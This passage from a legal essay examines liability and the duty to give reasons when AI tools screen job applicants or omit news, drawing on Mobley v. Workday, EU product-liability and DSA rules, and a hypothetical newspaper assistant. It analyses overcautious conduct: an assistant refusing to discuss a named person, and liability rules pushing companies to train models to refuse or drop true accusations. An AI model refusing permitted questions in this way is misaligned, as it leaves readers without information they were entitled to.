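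Before the ruling, Lin asked the lawyers who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that screened out everyone who had attended a historically black college. Golden (2024) thinks this question underlies the ruling, and describes the employer in the example as unaware of the filter. Without the agent theory, the employer could say it did not know about the filter, and the vendor could say it was not an employer.

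Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the job advertisements himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has bad effects is not the same as intending them. That left the claim of disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. A plaintiff can prove disparate impact without showing that anyone intended it.

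The main legal objection is that an agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, and employers cannot inspect Workday's algorithms. Chang replies that the law requires only a right of control, which employers keep because they can switch features off, audit the results, override them or end the contract. Chang seems right about the law, but this right makes little practical difference if recruiters never open the rejected applications. The theory is also hard to apply if employers control too little of the screening for Workday to count as anyone's agent, or so much that Workday only supplies a tool, like the maker of a spreadsheet.

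Workday told ITPro, in *'The claims in the suit are false'*, that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control". Chang would look at what recruiters do with the tools' recommendations. If recruiters are free to ignore them but almost never do, the vendor is in effect making the decision.

### Where the case stands

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. One of the disputed tools compares an applicant's skills with the job advertisement and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it recommended nobody, so nobody could have been denied a recommendation. Lin answered in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically, so giving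 a "low" rating might count as taking part. The order was preliminary, and its only direct effect was that people would be told about the case. It left open whether any disadvantage to older applicants came from Workday's algorithms or from the employers' own preferences.

Workday lost most of the arguments in 2026 as well. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains that Lin confirmed in March that job applicants can bring this type of age claim. She dismissed a disability claim by an applicant with cancer and asthma because nothing in the complaint suggested that the software could detect either. By June the plaintiffs were alleging that the software used "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment history, and Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin let that claim proceed.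 *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that she then refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim because an appeal would not bring the litigation materially closer to an end.

In September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the lawsuit as a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. So far, no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anybody, and the agent theory rests on one trial judge's reading of allegations.

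The main question in the November filings is whether Workday's AI caused the applicants' rejections. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the great majority of those who joined. It also argues that the applicants' own statements describe being turned down or ignored both by the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and by nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the feature was harmless, even though comparing customers with and without a feature is a good way to isolate its effect. People joined the lawsuit because they had been turned down, so they would report rejections from both groups of employers even if the software were biased. Most applications fail anyway. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, in which employers made about one offer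 for every 13 applications submitted through Workday.

Comparing the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications would be more informative. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert offered no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged did not include it. If that is still true in March, it will be a serious problem for the plaintiffs.

### Can a newspaper delegate its duty to give reasons?

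An institution that owes someone reasons must still give them when it buys a system that does not supply any. Most of these cases follow that principle, though no court put it in quite these words. The judge in Wisconsin needed reasons apart from the score, and the Houston district could not use its supplier's secrecy to excuse leaving teachers unable to check their scores.

The principle preserves only duties an institution already had. American employers generally don't have to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, and *Mobley* doesn't change that. So the principle helps the reader who asks about the road contract only if the newspaper owed readers an explanation before it started using the assistant.

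Morally, the newspaper plausibly did owe its readers an explanation. If a reporter had written a profile of the accusations against Calder and left out the gravest, a reader could have written to the editor and expected a sensible reply. Renting a model doesn't excuse the newspaper from replying. The Houston case also suggests that if the supplier won't tell a newspaper enough to answer such letters, the newspaper should stop using the assistant for questions about accusations against officials and give readers a search box for those instead.

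The legal case is much weaker. Loomis could lose his liberty and the teachers their jobs, whereas the reader lost information they probably had no legal right to. Newspapers have never had to cover every allegation or answer every question. Courts also require reasons partly so that people can appeal to a body that can reverse a decision, and no such body exists for a paragraph about a mayor. Creating one would let officials question a newsroom about its coverage, which is what the Swedish and Norwegian journalists' unions feared from much lighter paperwork.

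There may also be no single decision to explain. A criminal sentence or a credit refusal is dated and kept on file, but the assistant's answers vary, and the newspaper may not have kept the one the reader saw. The newspaper could then explain only the tendency, for example that the search tool often ranks the audit story too low. That would be enough for most readers, but not for a court reviewing a dismissal.

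The duty therefore carries over best as a professional duty that applies when somebody complains. The newspaper should find out what it can and tell the reader, and its contract with the AI company should not excuse it from doing so.

### Does the AI company share responsibility?

Under *Mobley* and the SCHUFA judgment, a vendor can share responsibility if its system makes the decision. There is a good argument for applying this principle to the AI company. Editors traditionally choose which accusations to include, and the newspaper has handed over that job. Even where the newspaper's lawyers wrote a rule, the model had to interpret it rather than apply it mechanically. The newspaper would still have to answer for choosing the assistant, even if the AI company shared responsibility.

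However, the agent theory works in employment law because the statutes name agents and forbid discrimination, whereas no statute forbids leaving a road contract out of an answer. Disparate impact claims also compare groups, such as applicants over and under 40, but there is no agreed measure of how much attention each accusation against a mayor deserves. Workday designs its software for hiring, while the developer of a general model may not know that a customer uses it to answer questions about county politics. The developer should be responsible for how the model tends to treat accusations in general, but it can hardly be responsible when the model misses one county's news.

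Chang also suggests that a company that only publishes a model's weights is not the agent of an employer who downloads and runs them, because the employer has not delegated anything to it. By the same reasoning, a newspaper that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would alone be responsible for the selection, though the developer might still be negligent if it hid a known defect.

The other limit comes from *Walters v. OpenAI*. Chang argues that the decision there remained with the user, Frederick Riehl, who wrote the prompt, judged the answer and saw that it was false. That argument is fair for false statements the user can recognise, but it does not work for omissions, because the reader who asked about Calder could not judge an allegation they had never heard of.

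California's employment regulations have included something like the agent theory since October 2025. They define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional function of the employer on its behalf, even if an automated system does part of the work. Chang expects vendors and employers to divide the cost through their contracts. A newspaper and an AI company could do the same, but their contract would only settle which of them pays, and the reader would still need an explanation from one of them.

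### A model that ranks news sources

Suppose the newspaper's assistant also searches other websites. The newspaper buys reliability scores from a vendor, whose model rates each site out of 100, and has told the assistant to ignore any site below 40. A two-person local site that reported on the audit in detail scores 31, so its articles never reach the reader.

This is close to the SCHUFA case. The newspaper draws strongly on a recorded number that affects every search, and an identifiable party loses out. The EU rule would probably not apply, since it protects people's data and the score is about a business. The site also has no right to appear in anybody's answers. But the court's reason for the rule fits well, because the newspaper can't explain the score of 31 and, without the rule, the vendor would not have to.

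The vendor should answer for the score and the newspaper for the cut-off. If the newspaper had written the criteria itself, for instance by excluding every site without a named editor, the vendor would be more like the maker of a spreadsheet, and the newspaper should answer for both the score and the cut-off.

The vendor might object that explanations help bad sites to cheat, as credit agencies could object about borrowers. The ruling on Dun & Bradstreet is a reasonable compromise for both. The vendor need not publish its formula, but it can tell the site that it would have scored 45 with a corrections page and named authors. A harder objection is that a reliability score is an opinion about journalism, which the vendor may be free to hold without justifying it to anyone. That is a good reason for the law not to intervene, although EU law already requires platforms to give reasons when they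 demote a user's post. But it does little to justify the newspaper's decision to buy scores that the vendor won't explain.

### A model that refuses to discuss a person

Suppose the assistant answers every question about Ruth Calder by saying it cannot discuss her. The refusal is easy to reproduce and concerns one named person, so in those respects it resembles a credit refusal more than the missing contract did. But Calder did not apply for anything, and she may welcome the refusal, although Jonathan Turley did not when ChatGPT blocked his name. A refusal could seriously hurt a self-employed architect whose clients look for her through assistants. If the person is a mayor with a road contract to explain, voters lose the most, and none of them has a right to an answer.

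The person named and the reader also need different explanations. Calder should be able to learn whether her name is on a list, why, and how to get it removed. Jonathan Zittrain could not find this out about his own name. Giving the reader the same explanation might reveal a private complaint, perhaps about a false accusation the reader had never heard. The reader doesn't need those details but does need to know that a restriction exists, which company imposed it, and that the newspaper's archive still has the articles.

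If the AI company put Calder's name on its filter without telling the newspaper, the case closely resembles the hidden college filter that Judge Lin asked about. The customer doesn't know about the restriction and the vendor has decided who gets through, so the AI company should give the reasons. The newspaper is responsible for a smaller failure, since one test question about the mayor would have exposed the refusal. If the newspaper put Calder's name in the system prompt, the model is only following the newspaper's instruction, and the AI company bears little responsibility.

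## Who should answer when the cause cannot be established

Suppose the reader complains about the missing road contract and the two companies blame each other. The newspaper says its system prompt is harmless, the AI company says its model mentions such contracts in tests, and neither will show anyone its records. Both statements may be true, because the newspaper's search tool could also have dropped the story. The reader can't find out, and so loses under the usual legal rule that people who make a claim have to prove it.

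### When the claimant has to prove the cause

The usual rule protects people from paying for what somebody else did. It works well after a collision between two cars, where both drivers saw what happened and anyone can inspect the wreckage. But with an AI product, the companies hold nearly all the evidence.

When victims must prove which layer was at fault, a company can save money by not preventing harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant will falsely accuse someone unless the company that runs it spends €40,000 on prevention. The accusation would cost the victim €100,000, and victims can prove which layer was at fault in one case out of ten. The company can then expect to pay €10,000 if it does nothing, which is €30,000 less than prevention would cost. If it had to pay whenever its product caused such harm, prevention would save it €60,000. When proof of fault is required,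 prevention saves the company money only if victims win more than four cases out of ten.

The rule also discourages companies from keeping records. Suppose the company could keep detailed logs for free, and that the logs would let victims prove their case half the time. Its expected liability would rise from €10,000 to €50,000, so it would do better to spend €40,000 on prevention. Keeping logs would therefore leave it €30,000 worse off. This incentive can matter even if nobody is hiding anything, because managers may simply never approve a budget for logging.

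*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and injuries caused by autonomous AI agents, argues that responsibility is misallocated if a developer can defend itself by saying it could not have foreseen a harm because the causal pathway was novel, complex or obscure. If only one victim in ten could prove the cause, a court could in theory restore companies' incentive to prevent harm by awarding that victim ten times the loss. But the other nine would still get nothing, and companies would have even more reason to keep the cause hidden.

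In the Calder case, this rule makes it easy for both companies to do nothing, because each can reply that the reader hasn't shown that it caused the omission.

### When the newspaper answers by default

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the law should treat an AI as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for inaccuracies in those summaries, and a company whose human agent signs a contract has to honour it. If a company could avoid liability in the same circumstances by blaming its AI, it would have a strong reason to replace its staff with AI, which would also be cheaper.

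MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, proposes that a company providing a chatbot should be liable for the chatbot's advice whenever a person would be liable for giving the same advice. The company should also have the same free speech defences as that person. MacCarthy argues that a disclaimer isn't enough, comparing it to a carmaker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail and that drivers shouldn't rely on them.

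This rule is morally justified because the newspaper chose to offer the assistant and benefits from it. Readers also know where to find the newspaper, and it can often act with the least effort. For example, it could add a link to the audit story beside the assistant's answers in an afternoon. Nobody has to identify which layer caused the decision first. The Munich court didn't do so when it attributed an AI Overview to Google without finding fault.

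The main objection is that the newspaper can't inspect or change the model. If only the AI company can do the €40,000 of prevention, a newspaper facing a €100,000 liability would pay the company to do it. A large media group might negotiate such a contract, but a regional newspaper would probably have to accept the standard terms. Klyman notes that developers often put use restrictions in their contracts with the firms that distribute their models, and that it is unclear how much these contracts change the developers' own policies.

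This could make the newspaper a moral crumple zone for the AI company. But the newspaper has more freedom than an editor with 200 summaries to approve, because it can decline to run the assistant. Schneier and Sanders accept that their rule would make some uses of AI unprofitable.

In the Calder case, the comparison with human writers supports only the claim that the newspaper has the same duty to reply as it would if a reporter had left out the contract. But the newspaper can't wait until it has established the cause before replying.

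### When the AI company answers by default

The argument for holding the developer accountable is that it controls the weights, has access to the evidence and can fix the model for every customer at once. Suppose 200 newspapers rent a model that tends to omit corruption allegations. If each spends €2,000 working around the problem, together they spend €400,000, whereas the developer could correct it once for €40,000.

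However, the developer would also have to answer for things it doesn't control, such as the newspaper's limit of five articles. If a newspaper knew the developer would pay, it would have less reason to test its own search tool. The developer might protect itself by forbidding its customers to use the model for questions about named people. The reader would also have to write to a company that knows nothing about Ruth Calder and can't add a link to the newspaper's website.

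Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that what a company owes a defamed person should depend on its role, since one company may pretrain a model, another tune it and a third offer it to the public. In their view, designers should take reasonable care in choosing training material, build filters, test for risks and keep updating the system. Designers should also warn users when a model has a heightened risk of defaming people, but a warning doesn't excuse careless design.

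Ayres and Balkin argue more broadly that laws that depend on intention could shield companies from liability when their programs have no intentions. They would therefore hold the people and companies behind an AI to an objective standard, such as reasonable care, whatever anyone intended. Where the law requires intention, they would have it presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI for a person. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also propose factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person.

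Ayres and Balkin propose that public figures should not have to prove actual malice under American defamation law. They argue that the reason for that rule doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and no fear of being sued. That is true of the program, but the company that trains it does fear lawsuits, and may train it to avoid true accusations as well as false ones. They also argue that the law doesn't protect deliberate defamation just because listeners want to hear it, but this doesn't address the concern that listeners will miss true statements.

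An objective standard also does not settle which layer failed. A claimant who has to show that the tuning was careless still needs the tuning records. A better rule would require each company to show that it took reasonable care with its own part. The newspaper could produce its prompt and its reviews of sample answers, and the developer could produce its test results.

### When both answer

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI usually leaves too many people responsible, rather than nobody. On his view, people are morally answerable for a harm, even if they are not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. A careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. His explanation may show that he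 doesn't deserve blame.

Kiener also rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices for everyone when more people contribute. If the lawyers' line in the system prompt and the developer's tuning were both at work, and either alone would have kept the road contract out, both companies are fully answerable. But if the AI company also had a filter that would have deleted the sentence, and the model never wrote it, the filter was an unused backup and doesn't make the company answerable for the omission.

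The theory fits the newspaper better than the developer. A newspaper plausibly has an obligation to guard against leaving its readers unaware of a serious allegation against their mayor. The developer of a general-purpose model has at most a weaker obligation about how the model treats accusations in general.

Kiener describes a practical dilemma that arises when many people are answerable. Demanding answers from all the engineers, testers, managers and users isn't feasible, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Letting the reader approach either company makes the problem manageable. This is morally justified because both companies benefit from the assistant and control parts of it, and the reader shouldn't need to know how they divided the work.

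If compensation is owed, how the companies split it affects whether they prevent the harm. Suppose two companies would each pay half of €100,000 in compensation, and only the developer can prevent the harm, at a cost of €40,000. The developer will do so, because its share would be €50,000. If the contract reduces its share to 30%, it will choose to pay €30,000 in compensation instead. The larger share should therefore fall on whichever company could have prevented the harm at lower cost. Splitting the compensation also gives each company a reason to keep logs, because good records can help it shift the cost to the other.

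A careful company may have to pay for a careless one, especially if the careless one goes bankrupt, but this seems acceptable when the injured person would otherwise get nothing. In the Calder case, neither company has to pay anything. Kiener allows that it may be appropriate to approach the people with the greatest responsibility first, which for a local story means the newspaper. It is probably best for the newspaper to reply to the reader and for the AI company to give the newspaper whatever information it needs.

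### When someone volunteers

Kiener has also argued that people involved with an AI system can take responsibility for its harms simply by declaring that they do. Critics object that a declaration can't create responsibility where there was none. Kiener's newer theory avoids this objection because it holds that the people involved are already answerable. When one of them volunteers to answer, that person permits others to hold them answerable, and doing so is no longer arbitrary.

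The newspaper's editor could state beside the assistant that she answers for what it tells readers. This wouldn't make her blameworthy for an omission she couldn't have prevented, since blame requires fault. But readers would know whom to write to, and the newspaper couldn't send them to the AI company instead.

The rule is weak because companies can decline, and those with the most to hide probably will. A law or a professional code could require this declaration from any company that offers an assistant for news. A duty to explain is much lighter than a duty to pay, so it is easier to impose on someone who has done nothing wrong.

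### How default liability could lead to refusals

A company can also avoid liability by refusing to answer. Suppose the assistant's answers in the earlier example are worth €60,000 in total, with €20,000 going to the company as revenue and €40,000 to readers. The table shows the gains and losses from each choice.

| Company's choice | Company's result if victims must prove the layer | Company's result if it pays by default | Result for everyone together |
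|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without prevention | +€10,000 | −€80,000 | −€40,000 |
| Answer with prevention | −€20,000 | −€20,000 | +€20,000 |
| Refuse to answer | €0 | €0 | €0 |

If victims must prove which layer caused the harm, the company does best by answering and ignoring the risk, which is the worst choice for everyone combined. If the company must pay by default, it refuses to answer, because answering carefully would mean bearing the whole cost of prevention and receiving only a third of the benefit. Refusing is better than ignoring the risk, but it forgoes the €20,000 that careful answers would have been worth to everyone combined.

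Large companies could face the same choice. Schneier and Sanders think the Munich ruling could be devastating for Google's AI Overviews. They estimate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. The estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces an overview, but even a hundredth of it would be 160 a second. Most of the errors are harmless, but one AI summary falsely called the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac a sex offender, and he is suing over it in Ontario.

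Amer and colleagues prove that, for some policies, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Their proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice. They add that withholding permitted information has its own dangers, since people may need it to recognise a risk or challenge a bad policy. A legal rule that tolerated no false accusations would therefore put pressure on companies to suppress true ones. A more sensible rule would require a low error rate and quick corrections.

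The missing road contract may result from this pressure. If a false accusation costs a company €100,000 and omitting a true one costs nothing, the company will train its model to leave accusations out. Making companies pay for omissions too would balance the incentives, but courts would then have to decide which accusations an answer must contain, which is a job for editors. Companies should therefore, by default, have a duty to explain omissions and, where appropriate, correct them. The same duty has to apply when a model refuses to answer, or companies could avoid it by training their models to refuse.

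### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes both companies answer for certain kinds of harm. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. If a defect causes damage, the product's manufacturer is liable even without fault, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component. A company also counts as the manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its own name on the product. If the newspaper sold the assistant under its own brand, both companies might be liable. The victim could claim the full amount from either, and the one that paid could seek a contribution from the other under national law. The contract between the companies can't limit what the victim receives.

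Suppose a user asks an assistant about two medicines, the assistant leaves out the warning that they are dangerous together, and the user becomes seriously ill. The user has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once the user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. According to a European Parliament summary, this is meant to help injured people prove their claims. The court must protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

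If the company doesn't disclose the evidence it should, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point in question is likely. The duty of disclosure covers only evidence that the company has, so a company that never kept logs can't hand them over, but it may still face this second presumption. The company can rebut either presumption with evidence, which gives it a reason to keep logs.

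These rules would remove much of the incentive to stay opaque, but they cover only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. They don't cover damage to reputation. If the assistant falsely said that Ruth Calder had been to prison, she would have no claim under the directive unless the accusation caused her a medically recognised illness. The Munich publishers would have no claim either, because only natural persons can claim compensation. The reader who never learned about the road contract has suffered none of these harms.

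It is also uncertain whether a bad answer makes software defective. In 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union held under the previous directive that wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. An assistant differs from a newspaper because the software composes the advice, but a company would rely on the comparison.

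The directive does not affect national rules on other kinds of harm, so a member state could adopt similar presumptions and disclosure duties for defamation by AI. For omissions, a weaker disclosure duty would be enough, requiring the AI company to give the newspaper the evidence it needs for its reply.

### Records and notices that would show the cause

Default rules matter less if outsiders can establish the cause. The simplest measure is a notice identifying which layer stopped an answer. When ChatGPT broke off at the name David Mayer, such a notice would have shown on the first day that a name filter outside the model had stopped it, though not whether OpenAI wanted that name on the list. A product can't display this kind of notice for a habit learned in tuning, because no component intervenes and the model just writes a different answer.

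A log of each answer would cover more cases. It should record the versions of the model and the system prompt, the documents the search tool supplied and anything a filter changed. In the Aachen case, where Google's AI Mode attached a doctor's name to accusations about someone else, a log would have listed every page the model received. If none of them named the doctor, the error arose when the model combined the pages with the user's question. Engineers would know from the log where to look, but not why the model made the error. Logs of readers' questions are sensitive, so a newspaper should delete them after a few months and could store the questions separately from the rest of the log.

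A change record for prompts and behaviour rules would show who wrote each line, who approved it and when it was in use. A complete record would have shown when the line that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was first approved, when it was withdrawn and whether a code update really restored it.

The record has to include internal guidelines as well as prompts. MacCarthy discusses a Meta document, revealed by Reuters, that permitted the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta apparently withdrew the language later. Without the document, an outsider who saw such a conversation might have taken it for a side effect of training. A change record would have shown that it was policy and who had approved it. Companies won't want to publish all of this, and newspapers have good reasons to keep editorial instructions from governments, but a court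 or an independent auditor could inspect the record in confidence.

The EU already requires something similar for users' posts. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which appears in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires hosting services to give a statement of reasons when they remove or demote a post as illegal or contrary to their terms. The service must give the facts and the legal or contractual ground, and explain how to contest the decision. Where relevant, it must also disclose whether the decision followed a complaint and whether it used automated means. If OpenAI had owed Jonathan Zittrain such a statement about the block on his name, he would have learned whether anyone had requested the block. Article 17 requires the service to identify the complainant only where strictly necessary, so a similar statement about Ruth Calder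 could leave out Peter Calder's name.

Article 17 applies only to information that a user of the service has provided, so it doesn't cover the assistant's answer. According to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the act on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot with this status. But search engines are not clearly hosting services. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the law professor Joan Barata says that ChatGPT doesn't seem to fit any of the act's three main categories. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026) suggests that treating AI companies like hosts could be a pragmatic solution, since people could then notify them of illegal outputs. However, the companies might also gain the hosts' protection from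 liability, which would be a large concession in return for a complaints procedure.

The designation will still help detect patterns across many answers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that from January 2027 OpenAI must undergo independent audits, give vetted researchers access to data, and assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and media pluralism. It is unclear how far these duties extend beyond ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Researchers could use the data to study whether ChatGPT tends to omit allegations against politicians, but they are unlikely to examine one county's mayor.

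Finally, each company could name a person responsible for its assistant. In an abstract included in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that non-human legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". AI agents sometimes have no such person. The AI Act encourages publishers to identify who holds editorial responsibility for AI-written text, but this doesn't extend to an assistant's private answers.

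After Google's overview called the Munich publishers dubious, Google told them that it could not process complaints at the email address they had used. A letter to a named person would have established when someone with authority over the product knew about the error, even though that person wouldn't have known the cause at once. Amer and colleagues say that accountable people need the information, time and authority to challenge outcomes, revise policies or suspend use. At the newspaper, that means someone who can read the logs, demand an explanation from the AI company and switch the assistant off for questions about the mayor until the company provides one.
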